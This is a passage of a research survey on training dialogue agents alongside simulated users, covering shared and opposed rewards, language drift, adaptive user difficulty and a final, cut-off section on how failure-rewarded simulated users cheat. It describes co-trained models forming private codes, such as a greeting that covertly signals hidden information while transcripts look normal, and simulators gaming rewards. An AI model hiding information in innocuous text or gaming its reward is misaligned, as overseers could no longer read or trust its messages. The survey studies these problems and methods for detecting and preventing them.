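In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained an agent and a simulated user, both recurrent networks that talked in sentences, on MultiWOZ. They compared a shared reward for success with separate rewards for each turn. The turn rewards favoured a user who gave new information, asked new questions and answered the agent correctly. Imitation alone gave 58.0% success. Training only the agent with turn rewards raised this to 70.3%, and training both raised it to 73.0%. With the shared reward, the figures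 were 70.7% and 71.6%. Updating the user as well as the agent added only 1 to 3 points, far less than in Liu and Lane's experiment.

The simulated user became more competent after reinforcement learning. In tests on unfamiliar services, the share of the agent's questions it left unanswered fell from 47% to 33%, and its repetition rate fell from 10% to 1.5%. In a comparison of 400 conversations, 14 assessors found the trained user more human-like 70.5% of the time. So a simulated user that is easier to serve can also be more realistic, at least when the original often ignores questions.

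### One reward for both, 2022

The simplest objective gives both sides the same reward for the same result. In Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, both receive 1 if the conversation meets the user's goal and 0 if it doesn't. Both therefore maximize

J(θ, φ) = probability that agent θ and simulated user φ meet the user's goal.

The dialogue system and the simulated user were both T5-small, a small pretrained language model, and they took turns learning for 200 conversations at a time. Failed conversations had no effect on either model because they earned a reward of 0 and the method didn't subtract an average reward. Training therefore only made both sides' words in successful conversations more likely. The average success rate across five runs rose from 91.0% to 97.1%, but the wording became less fluent, a common problem in joint training.

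A variation on Mia's airline conversation shows how this reward makes the user easier. Suppose she answers a broad request in full with probability p. The agent succeeds 90% of the time when she does and 60% of the time when she doesn't. Then

J = 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.3p.

The simulator can raise J just by raising p. If p goes from 0.4 to 0.9, success rises from 72% to 87% even if the agent doesn't change. The agent also gets less practice with vague replies, which fall from 60% of conversations to 10%.

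### Which side improved?

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, warned that joint training might lead the two sides to exploit the task. They also showed that testing an agent only with its training partner can be misleading. They built six frozen simulators for restaurant bookings, three agenda-based and three learned from data, and trained one agent with each. The agents trained with learned simulators succeeded with only 20 to 36% of agenda-based users. One reason was that the learned simulators seldom asked whether anything else was available, so those agents had little practice answering that question.

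Shi and colleagues then had 100 crowdworkers talk to each agent. The agent with the best score on its own simulator, 98.3%, ranked fourth of six by the share of crowdworkers' problems it solved. Ranking agents by their average score across all six simulators matched the crowdworker results better, with the same two best agents and the same worst one.

Liu, Ou and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on joint training itself in *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*. (This is not the Liu of Liu and Lane.) Both sides were small versions of GPT-2 and received the same 0-or-1 reward. The simulator learned first, with the agent fixed, and then the agent learned with the trained simulator fixed. Another agent learned with the original simulator. Each figure below comes from 1,000 conversations.

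| Agent | With the original user | With the trained user |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 83.0% | 86.9% |
| Trained with the original user | 86.5% | 90.1% |
| Trained with the trained user | 84.1% | 92.9% |

Training the agent and user together raised the result from 83.0% to 92.9%, but training the user adds 3.9 points even if the agent doesn't change (top row). With the original user, the jointly trained agent gained only 1.1 points, while the agent trained with that user gained 3.5. This 2.4-point difference could be due to chance, but the jointly trained agent's 8.8-point drop when it meets the original user is too large to be chance.

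In a test on recorded human conversations, the jointly trained agent succeeded 74.0% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the agent trained with the original simulated user and 71.5% for the imitation-only agent. However, the human side of a recording stays the same whatever the agent says, so this test doesn't measure how well an agent handles a user's reactions. None of these joint-training experiments, from Liu and Lane to Liu and colleagues, had people talk to the trained agents.

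### What carried over

Recent work still uses several parts of these methods. Phan and colleagues improve their simulator by reinforcement learning with feedback from simulated tasks and then freeze it, the same order that Liu and colleagues used in 2022. Wang and colleagues train sales-call agents with separate rewards and advantages for each role, as in Takanobu and colleagues' method.

*EAU* (2026) also adapts the simulated user while the agent learns, but the simulator does not have to be a trainable model. A separate "meta-agent" examines the training conversations and statistics, then changes the simulator, the environment and the training settings through code.

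The shared-success reward is less suitable for simulators built on large language models. Early simulators often failed to answer questions or state their goals, and rewarding success helped correct this. The newer simulators tend to volunteer too much information, and the same reward would encourage that.

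## Why can an agent and its simulated partner drift away from ordinary language?

When an agent and a simulated user share a reward for success, training them together can change what their words mean. The tau-bench reward depends only on the final database and a few required figures, so it doesn't restrict what else the agent and the simulated user write. If both models are learning, a message earns reward when the partner responds usefully to it, whether or not a person would understand it. The resulting movement away from ordinary human language or its usual meanings is called language drift.

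### A game with two messages

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described signalling games, in which one player knows something and sends a message, and another player sees only the message and acts. Suppose a simulated user, Mia, is equally likely to want to cancel her flight or change it. She can send only the word "cancel" or the word "change", and the agent then cancels or changes the flight. Both models get a reward of 1 if the agent does what Mia wanted and 0 if it doesn't.

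| | Agent reads the words normally | Agent reads them swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia uses the words normally | 1 | 0 |
| Mia swaps them | 0 | 1 |

If a simulated customer and an agent both swap the meanings of "cancel" and "change," they earn the same full reward as a pair that uses the words normally. But when a real customer writes "cancel," the agent always changes the flight instead and gets zero reward. Likewise, if the speaker replaces each longer message with a different one from a fixed list, and the listener learns the list, every conversation ends as it did before and earns the same reward.

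Whether training leads a pair to such a code depends on where the pair starts. Let p be the probability that Mia uses the words normally and q the probability that the agent reads them normally. The expected reward is

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Raising p changes J at the rate 2q − 1, and raising q changes it at the rate 2p − 1. If both start above one half, training pushes both towards normal use. Models that already know English start far above one half for a word like "cancel", so the reward doesn't push them to change its meaning. Drift is more likely where English leaves a choice open, or where another way of communicating earns more reward than plain English. The two models may drop words that the listener doesn't need, or give a new meaning to a word that had no settled use in either model.

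### Broken grammar, changed meanings and private conventions

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In its game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener must identify which one.

| Kind of drift | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: broken grammar | "is cat?" for "is it a cat?" | A fluency score |
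| Semantic: changed meanings | "tree" for the ground | Comparing the message with what it describes |
| Pragmatic: a private convention in fluent text | "Mike has a hat", when he has one in both scenes, and the listener still picks correctly | An outsider who fails where the partner succeeds |

A fluency score is the probability that a general language model assigns to a message. It can catch "is cat?" but not "the tent is in the tree" or "Mike has a hat", because both are good English.

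Lazaridou and colleagues isolated the private convention by letting the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the scene, so every message was fluent and true. They then let more and more parts of the two models learn from the shared reward.

| What learns | Success with the training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
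| Also the listener's image network | 96% | 88% |

Results with people changed little, but the simulated partner went from 4 points behind them to 8 points ahead. The partner was evidently getting something from the captions that people couldn't.

A simulated user could learn to signal hidden information through its greeting. Suppose it opens with "Hello" when its hidden instruction lets it accept a cancellation and "Hi" when it doesn't. The agent learns to rely on the greeting and stops asking whether the user would accept a cancellation. A transcript would look normal, but a real customer's greeting doesn't carry this information.

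### Keeping the partner fixed

The pair can't develop a code if only one side learns, so one remedy is to keep the partner fixed. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) did this for negotiation in *Deal or No Deal?*. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player's private values for the items add up to 10 points, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people, trained a recurrent network to imitate them, and then improved it by reinforcement learning against a copy of itself. They kept the copy fixed because the models diverged from human language when both were updated.

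They also made one supervised update on the human negotiations after every four reinforcement learning updates. A supervised update makes the model's predictions more like what people wrote, which undoes some of the change in wording that the reward caused.

| Agent | Points with the imitation model | Points with people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
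| Also reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |

The trained agent could still converse with people, and few of them seemed to realize they were talking to a machine. But while training raised its score by 1.7 points with the fixed partner, it lowered its score by 0.4 with people, who also reached fewer deals with it. Keeping the partner fixed prevents the two from inventing a code together, but the agent can still overfit to the partner's habits.

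### Grounding the words in a picture

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measures drift directly in a translation game. One model translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both models learned from translated talks before playing the game with image captions. The first model's reward is the probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence. The intermediate English is free to change, and comparing it with a human translation shows how far it has drifted.

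The researchers tried adding two terms to the reward:

log p(German | English) + β₁ · log p(English) + β₂ · log p(image | English).

The middle term is a fluency score. The last term is a visual grounding score. A separate model, trained on pictures and captions, rates how well the English message matches the picture that the caption describes. The results are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

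| Training in the game | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second model only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both models, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with fluency and grounding | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With only the task reward, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by 15. Messages repeated words ("table table table"), and one model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions that called for "child". "Punk" never went with a child in the training data, so the two models must have invented this use. Training only the second model produced about three quarters of the German gain without any drift.

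The fluency term fixed much of the grammar, but some of the meaning was still lost. In one example, the message produced with that term described an old man in a jacket, but only the grounded message described the jacket as black. Lee and colleagues saw no cases like "punk" in the model trained with both terms.

In customer service, the hidden instruction could take the place of the picture. A separate model would check whether the simulated user's messages match the goal in that instruction. This check would catch Mia writing "change" when she means "cancel". It would miss the greeting, because "Hello" is consistent with any goal.

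### Periodic re-teaching

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same translation game to test a method that needs neither pictures nor further human text. It repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current models, the students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher that writes English produce messages for many examples.
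4. Train the student that writes English to imitate those messages, again for a limited time.
5. Keep that student fixed while its partner adapts to it, then start again.

A student that imitates its teacher only briefly learns the teacher's regular patterns more easily than its oddities, so each round filters out some of the new code the teacher has developed. In most rounds, the student's English was more fluent than its teacher's. But if the teachers train together for too long, their language has already drifted by the time the students copy it.

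Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Re-teaching raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level, but it held back drift only while it continued. When the researchers stopped re-teaching partway and went on with ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept improving.

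Supervised updates on human text also controlled the drift when they had enough weight, but the German score then ended 0.9 or 3.6 points below the result for re-teaching, depending on which of two higher weights was used. With a low weight, the English still drifted. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports another weakness in each method and combines the two. Mixing in supervised updates can lead to a collapse late in training, while re-teaching leaves the model worse at predicting human text. All these messages were single sentences sent in one direction, so the experiments don't show how re-teaching would work in a conversation of many turns.

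### What a KL penalty misses

In the cartoon game, a speaker trained without a KL penalty for moving away from the original captioning model produced strings such as "camping camping", and people picked the right scene 62% of the time. With the penalty, its messages became far more fluent and people succeeded 69% of the time. Also training the speaker against a fixed listener raised this to 75%. People did slightly better, at 78%, with a captioning model that had never played the game. They did best, at up to 87%, with speakers that left the captioning model unchanged and learned only which of its 20 suggested captions to send.

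The penalty is good at stopping gibberish because gibberish is very improbable under the reference model, but the penalty for a private convention can be small. Suppose the reference model opens with "Hello" or "Hi" equally often. If Mia's greeting depends entirely on her hidden instruction, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, for the whole conversation. With the weight of 0.04 from the earlier examples, the penalty is about 0.03 points of reward. If asking Mia directly leads to success 90% of the time and reading the greeting always does, the convention adds 0.10 to the average reward before the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent the convention would also prevent many useful changes.

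### Testing with unseen partners

A cross-play test can reveal a private convention of any kind. Researchers train several pairs separately, then test every speaker with every listener. If the original pairs succeed and the mixed pairs fail, the pairs have probably settled on different codes. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a set of strategies that work together, such as all those that use English or all those that use French, and identifies the conventions in a population from the table of cross-play scores.

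A new listener may be able to learn a private code if it has time to train. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, trained a speaker to describe rules to a listener in eight invented symbols. A fresh listener learned to use the frozen speaker's messages within 2,000 training steps and eventually did almost as well as the original listener, which shows that the symbols carried information about the rules. Customers don't get this training, so an agent's evaluation should measure how well it communicates in its first conversation with a new partner.

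The newcomer should also come from outside the training population. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) proves that if coordination depends on compatible languages, three or more agents trained with one another converge on a similar language. This rules out a separate code for each pair, but the whole population could still share a code that nobody else understands.

With user simulators, a low cross-play score doesn't always mean that the agent and its training partner have developed a private convention. The unfamiliar simulator may be harder to serve, or the agent may have overfitted to its partner in some other way. Researchers can check for a private convention by having people read the simulated user's messages and say what the user wants. If the agent regularly acts on details that the readers can't find, the messages contain one.

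Developers can also include the outsider in training. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) rewards a model for writing text that a second, "junior" model can continue, though it tests this only on school mathematics. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) instead tests two agents on the same events and lets them use only the terms they rarely disagree on. With fine-tuned language models, this cut disagreement by 51%.

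### Evidence from newer language models

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to play a version of Among Us, in which the crew members talk and then vote on which player is the imposter. When the KL penalty was too weak, the models began to output random tokens within a few iterations. When all the crew members learned at once, they sometimes adopted a convention of sending blank lines and voting out the only player who spoke, the imposter. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail with a crew member who hadn't learned the convention or an imposter who had. Keeping one crew member frozen fixed the problem.

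Joint training can also make messages meaningless. In a small pilot, Capone had two copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model play the game with invented symbols. In all eight runs with only the task reward, the speaker ended up sending nearly the same message for every rule. Once that happens, the listener learns to ignore the message, and the speaker gets no reward for varying it. Adding a reward for messages that depend on the speaker's input prevented this in seven of eight tests.

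Joint training can succeed. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reused the task of dividing books, hats and balls, and found that language models trained on their own games improved greatly when the players' interests fully or partly coincided.

A human partner can follow a convention that forms during a conversation because they see it form. People who talk repeatedly about the same things shorten their descriptions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained models to do this within a conversation, which made their behaviour more like people's. The silent crew members, however, formed their conventions during training, where no newcomer could have seen it happen.

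A model can also drift without a partner, so strange wording doesn't prove that an agent and its partner share a private code. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with a reward only for the final answer, and compared them with models trained to imitate worked solutions. For Llama and Gemma, other models were worse at following the reward-trained reasoning. Even separate runs of the same model were worse at following one another, so each run had drifted in its own direction. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no drift. Agents in *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also collapsed into repetitive phrasing while learning simple games alone.

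Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. Their measure counts a model as drifting when it becomes more certain of correct answers than people are, so the proof doesn't show that readable wording must lower reward. In the translation game, the fluency and grounding terms improved both the English and the German.

None of this recent evidence concerns user simulators. The closest experiment, by Zeng and colleagues, used a frozen simulator, so the agent could exploit its phrasing but the two couldn't develop a private code. Yu and colleagues trained both sides, and their agents improved with unfamiliar simulators and with people. A strong private code would have made that improvement unlikely, though the agents and simulators could still have shared a weak one. Private language between a co-trained agent and simulated user is therefore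 a well-founded risk that researchers have yet to demonstrate with large language models.

### What opposed rewards change

If the simulated user earns reward when the agent fails, they no longer both gain from a shared code. In the two-message game, the simulator's reward becomes 1 − J. Whenever the agent reads "cancel" correctly more than half the time, Mia gains by using the word with the other meaning, and if the agent adapts, by switching back. The only stable point is p = q = ½, where her words carry no information and the agent is right half the time. The greeting convention also disappears, because it would help the agent.

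An adversarial simulator is rewarded when the agent fails, and the agent fails more often when the simulator uses broken grammar or changes what words mean. A purely adversarial simulator may therefore drift further from English than a cooperative one. Wording that doesn't affect the outcome can drift too, since neither the agent's reward nor the simulator's depends on it. An adversarial simulator also does nothing to keep the agent's private reasoning readable.

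In most designs, the agent's and simulator's rewards are only partly opposed. If both also earn something for finishing the conversation, for example, they can still gain from a code that helps them finish. The negotiators in *Deal or No Deal?* competed for the same items, but both scored zero without an agreement, and they still drifted away from ordinary language when both learned.

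## How is a simulated user made harder as the agent improves?

Researchers make simulated users harder by changing a list of difficult behaviours, the user's starting profile, the rules about what the user discloses, or the weights of the model that writes the user's messages. Not all of these methods take the agent's performance into account.

### A list of difficult behaviours

The simplest method is to write a list of user behaviours by hand. Shim and colleagues chose four, based on marketing research and records of people talking to language models. The right-hand column shows the relative fall in the agent's success compared with a cooperative user, averaged over five agents and two benchmarks.

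| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable service | Asks for something the agent's tools can't do, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option | 12% |
| Small talk | Brings up unrelated topics and complains if the agent ignores them | 29% |
| Impatience | Insults, threatens or hurries the agent | 11% |
| Incomplete messages | Writes "Book train, 2", or sends "I want to res" by accident | 18% |

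The simulated user becomes impatient when the agent reports a failure, or when the user has supplied everything and the task is still unfinished. Each such event raises the chance of an angry reply, and after the first angry reply the user stays cynical.

None of this difficulty should come from missing information, so a language model tracks which parts of the goal the simulated user has conveyed. If a message breaks off early, the tracker marks the lost part as unsent, and the user supplies it later. Another model stops the user from ending the conversation too soon. Shim and colleagues also checked each finished conversation and reran it if the user had left out anything essential.

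The behaviours lead to different mistakes. With small talk, agents more often failed to book anything. With angry users, they apologized far more, which used up part of their 30-step limit. GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest agent in the study, completed 92.7% of MultiWOZ booking tasks with the cooperative user, and no single behaviour lowered that by more than 4.5 points. Small talk and incomplete messages together lowered it to 76.1%. Combining behaviours is therefore one way to keep a fixed list of behaviours difficult for a better agent.

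Training on the four difficult behaviours also helps. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4.1-mini's successful conversations. When trained only on conversations with cooperative users, the model averaged 78.8% across the cooperative user and the four difficult ones. With an equal mixture of the four difficult behaviours, it averaged 86.9%, and its success with requests for unavailable services rose from 61.2% to 85.7%. Increasing the share of incomplete messages raised success with those from 78.4% to 82.3% but barely changed the average. The model learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the researchers set the proportions in advance. Adjusting them during training would require a measure of how useful each user is to the current agent.

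### Two ways to reward difficulty

Let p be the agent's success rate with a particular simulated user. A zero-sum reward gives the user 1 − R for a conversation in which the agent earns R, which averages 1 − p. Giving the user −R has the same effect. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) follows this principle when it searches for the valid user with whom a fixed agent does worst.

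A target-success reward is highest when the agent's success rate p is near a chosen value, usually one half. One version is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is 1 when the agent succeeds half the time and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. The table applies both rewards to the three earlier versions of Mia, using invented success rates.

| Version of Mia | Early: p | Zero-sum | Target | Later: p | Zero-sum | Target |
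|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds her destination until asked | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Complains at length before each answer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Never identifies herself | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The zero-sum reward is always highest for the Mia who never identifies herself, although the agent can learn nothing from her. The target reward is highest for the withholding Mia early on and for the complaining Mia later, so it selects a harder user as the agent improves and an easier one if the agent gets worse. Designers who know the best achievable score with each user can instead use regret, the gap between that score and the agent's, as the reward.

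A zero-sum reward can be computed from one conversation, but a target reward requires several with the same user to estimate p. The estimate can be poor when there are few conversations. With four, the ideal user has a one in eight chance that they all end the same way, in which case it earns nothing.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, give a mathematical reason for aiming at one half. They analyse REINFORCE, the basic learning method, with the average reward subtracted. If the gradients of the agent's log probabilities are of similar size after successes and failures, the expected squared size of an update is proportional, within constant bounds, to

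p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

This is the variance of a 0-or-1 reward. It peaks at p = 1/2 and falls to zero at either end.

The exact target success rate matters less for GRPO. GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the average squared advantage is 1 in every mixed group (one with both successes and failures), and the amount of signal depends on how many groups are mixed. With eight rollouts per group, 99% of groups are mixed when the success rate p is 0.5, 83% when it is 0.2, and 57% when it is 0.1. Any success rate from 20% to 80% therefore gives at least five-sixths of the maximum signal, so avoiding users with whom the agent almost always fails or almost always succeeds is more important than hitting 50% exactly.

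### Choosing the starting profile

*SEAD* (Dai, Gao et al., 2026) applies a target success rate to the user's state at the start of a conversation. Its agent, built at the delivery company Meituan, phones restaurant owners and tries to persuade them to join a promotion. Each simulated owner starts with one of five levels of cooperation, four of emotion and six of trust, giving 120 possible starting states. Each profile also includes behaviours, such as asking whether the caller is an AI or worrying about the cost, from a library based on more than 100,000 real conversations.

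One round of training goes as follows:

1. A program called the profile controller picks 60 profiles, at random in the first round.
2. A frozen language model plays each owner. It updates the owner's cooperation, emotion and trust as the agent talks, and the call ends when the owner agrees or refuses, or after 15 turns.
3. The agent earns 1 if the owner agrees and 0 otherwise, and learns from the results by GRPO. (This version subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the argument for aiming at one half applies more directly.)
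4. The controller updates the completion rate for each starting state and uses it to choose the next profiles.

The probability of choosing a profile is proportional to 1 − |CR − 0.5|, where CR is the completion rate. Here are some of the resulting weights, next to those from the steeper formula in the Mia example:

| Completion rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAD: 1 − \|CR − 0.5\| | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
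| Steeper: 1 − 2\|CR − 0.5\| | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A profile that the agent can never persuade keeps half the weight of an ideal one. Suppose 60 of the 120 states are impossible and the agent succeeds half the time with the other 60. The impossible states would receive a third of the conversations, compared with half under random sampling and none under the steeper formula. Keeping some weight on them may be worthwhile, because a profile that is impossible for today's agent may be possible for a better one, and the controller would never try it again if its weight were zero.

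The controller also uses somewhat outdated completion rates. Each round has half as many profiles as there are states, so a state's rate is based partly on conversations with earlier, weaker versions of the agent.

After training, the 14-billion-parameter agent completed 52.0% of calls, up from 38.7%. GPT-4o completed 44.2% and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model 39.0%. The agent's successful calls also became shorter, falling from an average of 10.5 turns to 9.6.

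The simulated restaurant owner determines whether a call succeeded, both in the training reward, which comes from the role-play model's final state, and in the completion rate, which counts calls in which the owner agreed. The agent also starts from the same Qwen model that plays the owner. The agent may have become more persuasive in general, or it may have learned what makes this particular model agree. Dai and colleagues report no test with real restaurant owners or an unfamiliar simulator that could distinguish these explanations.

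Most of the improvement didn't depend on adjusting the difficulty:

| Configuration | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 38.7% |
| Trained with the frozen user, no profile controller | 47.7% |
| With varied starting profiles | 50.2% |
| With profiles chosen by completion rate | 52.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning against a frozen user accounts for 9 of the 13.3 points. Choosing profiles by completion rate added 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. If each figure came from 1,000 calls, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points. A small effect would not be surprising, because the formula never makes one starting state more than twice as likely as another.

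The same feedback can adjust tasks instead of users. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a request, a menu of tools and the correct tool call, and another to solve the task. The generator earns the full difficulty reward if the solver succeeds in 25 to 75% of eight attempts, less outside that range, and nothing if every attempt fails. A 1.5-billion-parameter solver's average on five benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 47.8%. The final score was 6.2 points lower with a frozen generator, and 4.3 points lower without the difficulty reward. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the steeper formula above to train a generator of mathematics problems, but defines p as the share of the solver's answers that match its most common one. A problem therefore counts as too easy if the solver always gives the same wrong answer. Guo and colleagues use exp(−β(p − 0.5)²),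 where β controls how sharply the reward falls as p moves away from one half. They fine-tune the generator on its own tasks, giving more weight to those that earned higher rewards. Their method improved a 7-billion-parameter agent by up to 40.3%. A task generator finishes before the solver starts, whereas a simulated user keeps replying and can change the outcome at any turn.

### Editing the rules of disclosure

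A user also becomes harder to serve if it reveals less. *RLVER* (2025), which trains agents to respond with empathy, forbids its more challenging user to reveal the hidden objectives of the conversation. This user gives more background instead, to keep the total information similar. It also runs on a different language model, chosen to follow this rule more strictly, so any difference between the two versions may be partly due to the model.

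A strict rule can also teach the agent bad habits. When Bao and colleagues trained an agent with ordinary GRPO and masked 40% of the user's sentences, about 70% of training conversations contained an exact repeat of an earlier tool call.

*EAU* uses two kinds of simulated user. One is a language model, and the other follows explicit rules that turn the agent's message into a reply. The rule-based user's settings include how many facts it reveals in one reply and how often it volunteers information. The meta-agent is a coding agent, usually Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. It can change the rules, these settings, the number of turns and the intermediate rewards without stopping the training run. It keeps notes on what worked and can use them in up to five successive runs.

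The coding agent can't make training harder until the trained agent's recent success rate reaches 0.80. This rule blocked four changes to the turn limit on ColBench, a benchmark in which the trained agent writes a Python function by questioning a simulated colleague who can see the finished code. The rule is more cautious than SEAD's, which favours users with whom the agent has a success rate of 0.5.

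The overall score averages results from seven interactive environments and two ColBench measures. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, EAU scored 0.627, compared with 0.545 for InfoPO, the strongest earlier reinforcement learning method. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, the reported scores were 0.615 and 0.544, but EAU's individual results average 0.624, which also matches the paper's stated 14.7% gain. GPT-4o-mini, a different language model from the training simulator, played the user in these tests, so the gains don't depend on testing with the same simulator. On tau2-bench, EAU averaged 21.5%, while PPO, the learning algorithm EAU uses, averaged 18.5% without the coding agent.

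The ablations on ColBench give a better idea of where the improvement came from. All of these figures are for the smaller agent.

| Training | ColBench success |
|---|---|
| PPO with language-model users | 0.200 |
| PPO with rule-based users | 0.177 |
| PPO with an equal mixture | 0.213 |
| Coding agent with only a general instruction to improve training | 0.207 |
| Full EAU | 0.600 |

Mixing the two kinds of user made almost no difference by itself, relative to standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04 across repeated tests. A coding agent with a general instruction did no better. But that comparison removed both the rule-based user and the detailed instructions for intervening during a run, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

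The record of changes also doesn't show the user becoming steadily harder. In the two ColBench runs the paper analyses in detail, the coding agent raised the number of facts per reply from one to three, which led the user to give away the reference solution. It also made the user volunteer information more often. Training success rose, but the share of turns in which the agent being trained asked a question fell from 40% to 26%. Both changes made the user easier, and the coding agent reversed them. Shortening conversations from ten turns to six made the task harder, but the coding agent reversed that too because it lowered ColBench's more lenient pass score by 0.246.

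One of its useful interventions fixed a counter that ignored turns in which the agent both asked and answered a question. This error had caused 41% of conversations to deadlock. Some of the large gain therefore seems to have come from correcting the training system, not from matching the user's difficulty to the agent.

The comparison with earlier methods also didn't equalize compute. EAU could use several training runs, including ones it abandoned, in addition to the compute used by the coding agent itself. The coding agent could also change the mixture of rule-based and language-model users, but it kept the mixing rate at 0.5 throughout both analysed runs. Success rates with the two kinds of user differed by 0.29, which was a possible reason to change the mixture, but the experiment provides no evidence about whether doing so would help.

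### Training the user's weights

A simulator can learn to be harder without a reward for making the agent fail. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one to resist pressure from agents in sales, hiring and other business calls. Before each reply, the simulator writes out what the agent is trying to do, what the user cares about, and what to do next. It also updates the user's trust, emotion, patience and participation.

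The simulator first learned to imitate generated conversations. GRPO training then rewarded it for following the required format, staying in character, reasoning well, and acting on its own reasoning, as well as for strategy, which included recognizing a trap and responding with a logical counterargument. The test set had 220 examples of 11 manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to money already spent. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 32-billion-parameter simulator scored 74.5 for strategy, compared with 57.2 for DeepSeek-R1 and 52.9 for the original Qwen model when it reasoned before replying. For the 8-billion-parameter version, imitation raised the strategy score from 53.5 to 56.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 60.0.

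Zhang and colleagues then used the finished simulator to train a sales agent and a hiring agent. Both did better than agents trained with DeepSeek-R1 as the user, especially with assertive customers on a budget and with cautious, exacting experts. This is evidence that training with a user who bargains helps. But the simulator stopped learning before the agent started, so it couldn't become harder as the agent improved.

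Wang and colleagues trained their customer simulator alongside the sales agent, rewarding it for realistic behaviour and rational decisions rather than for failed sales. The sales agent's reward rose from 0.30 to 0.32, fell to about 0.25 as the customer changed, and then recovered to above its starting level. The customer's reward fell to 0.63 and later climbed to about 0.85. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the customer becoming both more realistic and harder to persuade. They slowed the customer's learning by updating it half as often as the sales agent and at a tenth of the learning rate.

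An agent trained with three frozen customer models, chosen at random, succeeded with only 64.2% of unfamiliar simulated customers, compared with 89.6% for the co-trained agent. This gap is weak evidence about whether a well-chosen fixed mixture could match co-training, because training with this mixture barely improved the agent, which had started at 62.8% before reinforcement learning. Training with just one of the three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced the best one-sided result, 84.6%. The mixture may have worked poorly because the three customers required conflicting strategies.

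As a comparison with SEAD, Dai and colleagues trained a simulated user against the agent, with both learning from the outcome of each call. The agent completed 35.2% of calls after this training, compared with 47.7% when the user stayed frozen and 38.7% before any training. Neither the trained-user nor the frozen-user version had a profile controller. SEAD keeps the role-play model frozen because the trained one tended to accept or refuse regardless of what the agent did.

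## How does a simulated user cheat when it is rewarded for the agent's failures?

A simulated user that is rewarded when the agent fails can earn the same reward by finding a real weakness in the agent or by making the task impossible. Making the task impossible is easier to learn because it works against every agent, while a real weakness has to be found and disappears once the agent learns to handle it.

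The simulated user controls most of what decides the outcome. It has the facts the agent needs and is the agent's only source for the goal. In persuasion tasks, the user's yes or no also determines whether the agent succeeds. Tau-bench determines success by checking the database instead, but the user still controls the information and the goal.

### Six ways to cheat

In these invented exchanges, Mia has her usual instruction to move her flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the same day, or accept a cancellation and a new booking. The last row uses the retail customer who wants to know how much two choices would save.

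| Route | The agent writes | The simulated user replies | Why the agent earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a required fact | "What is your user ID or reservation number?" | "You're the airline. You look it up." | It can't identify the booking |
| Changing the goal | "I've cancelled the old flight. Shall I book San Francisco?" | "No, make it Seattle." | The correct database shows San Francisco |
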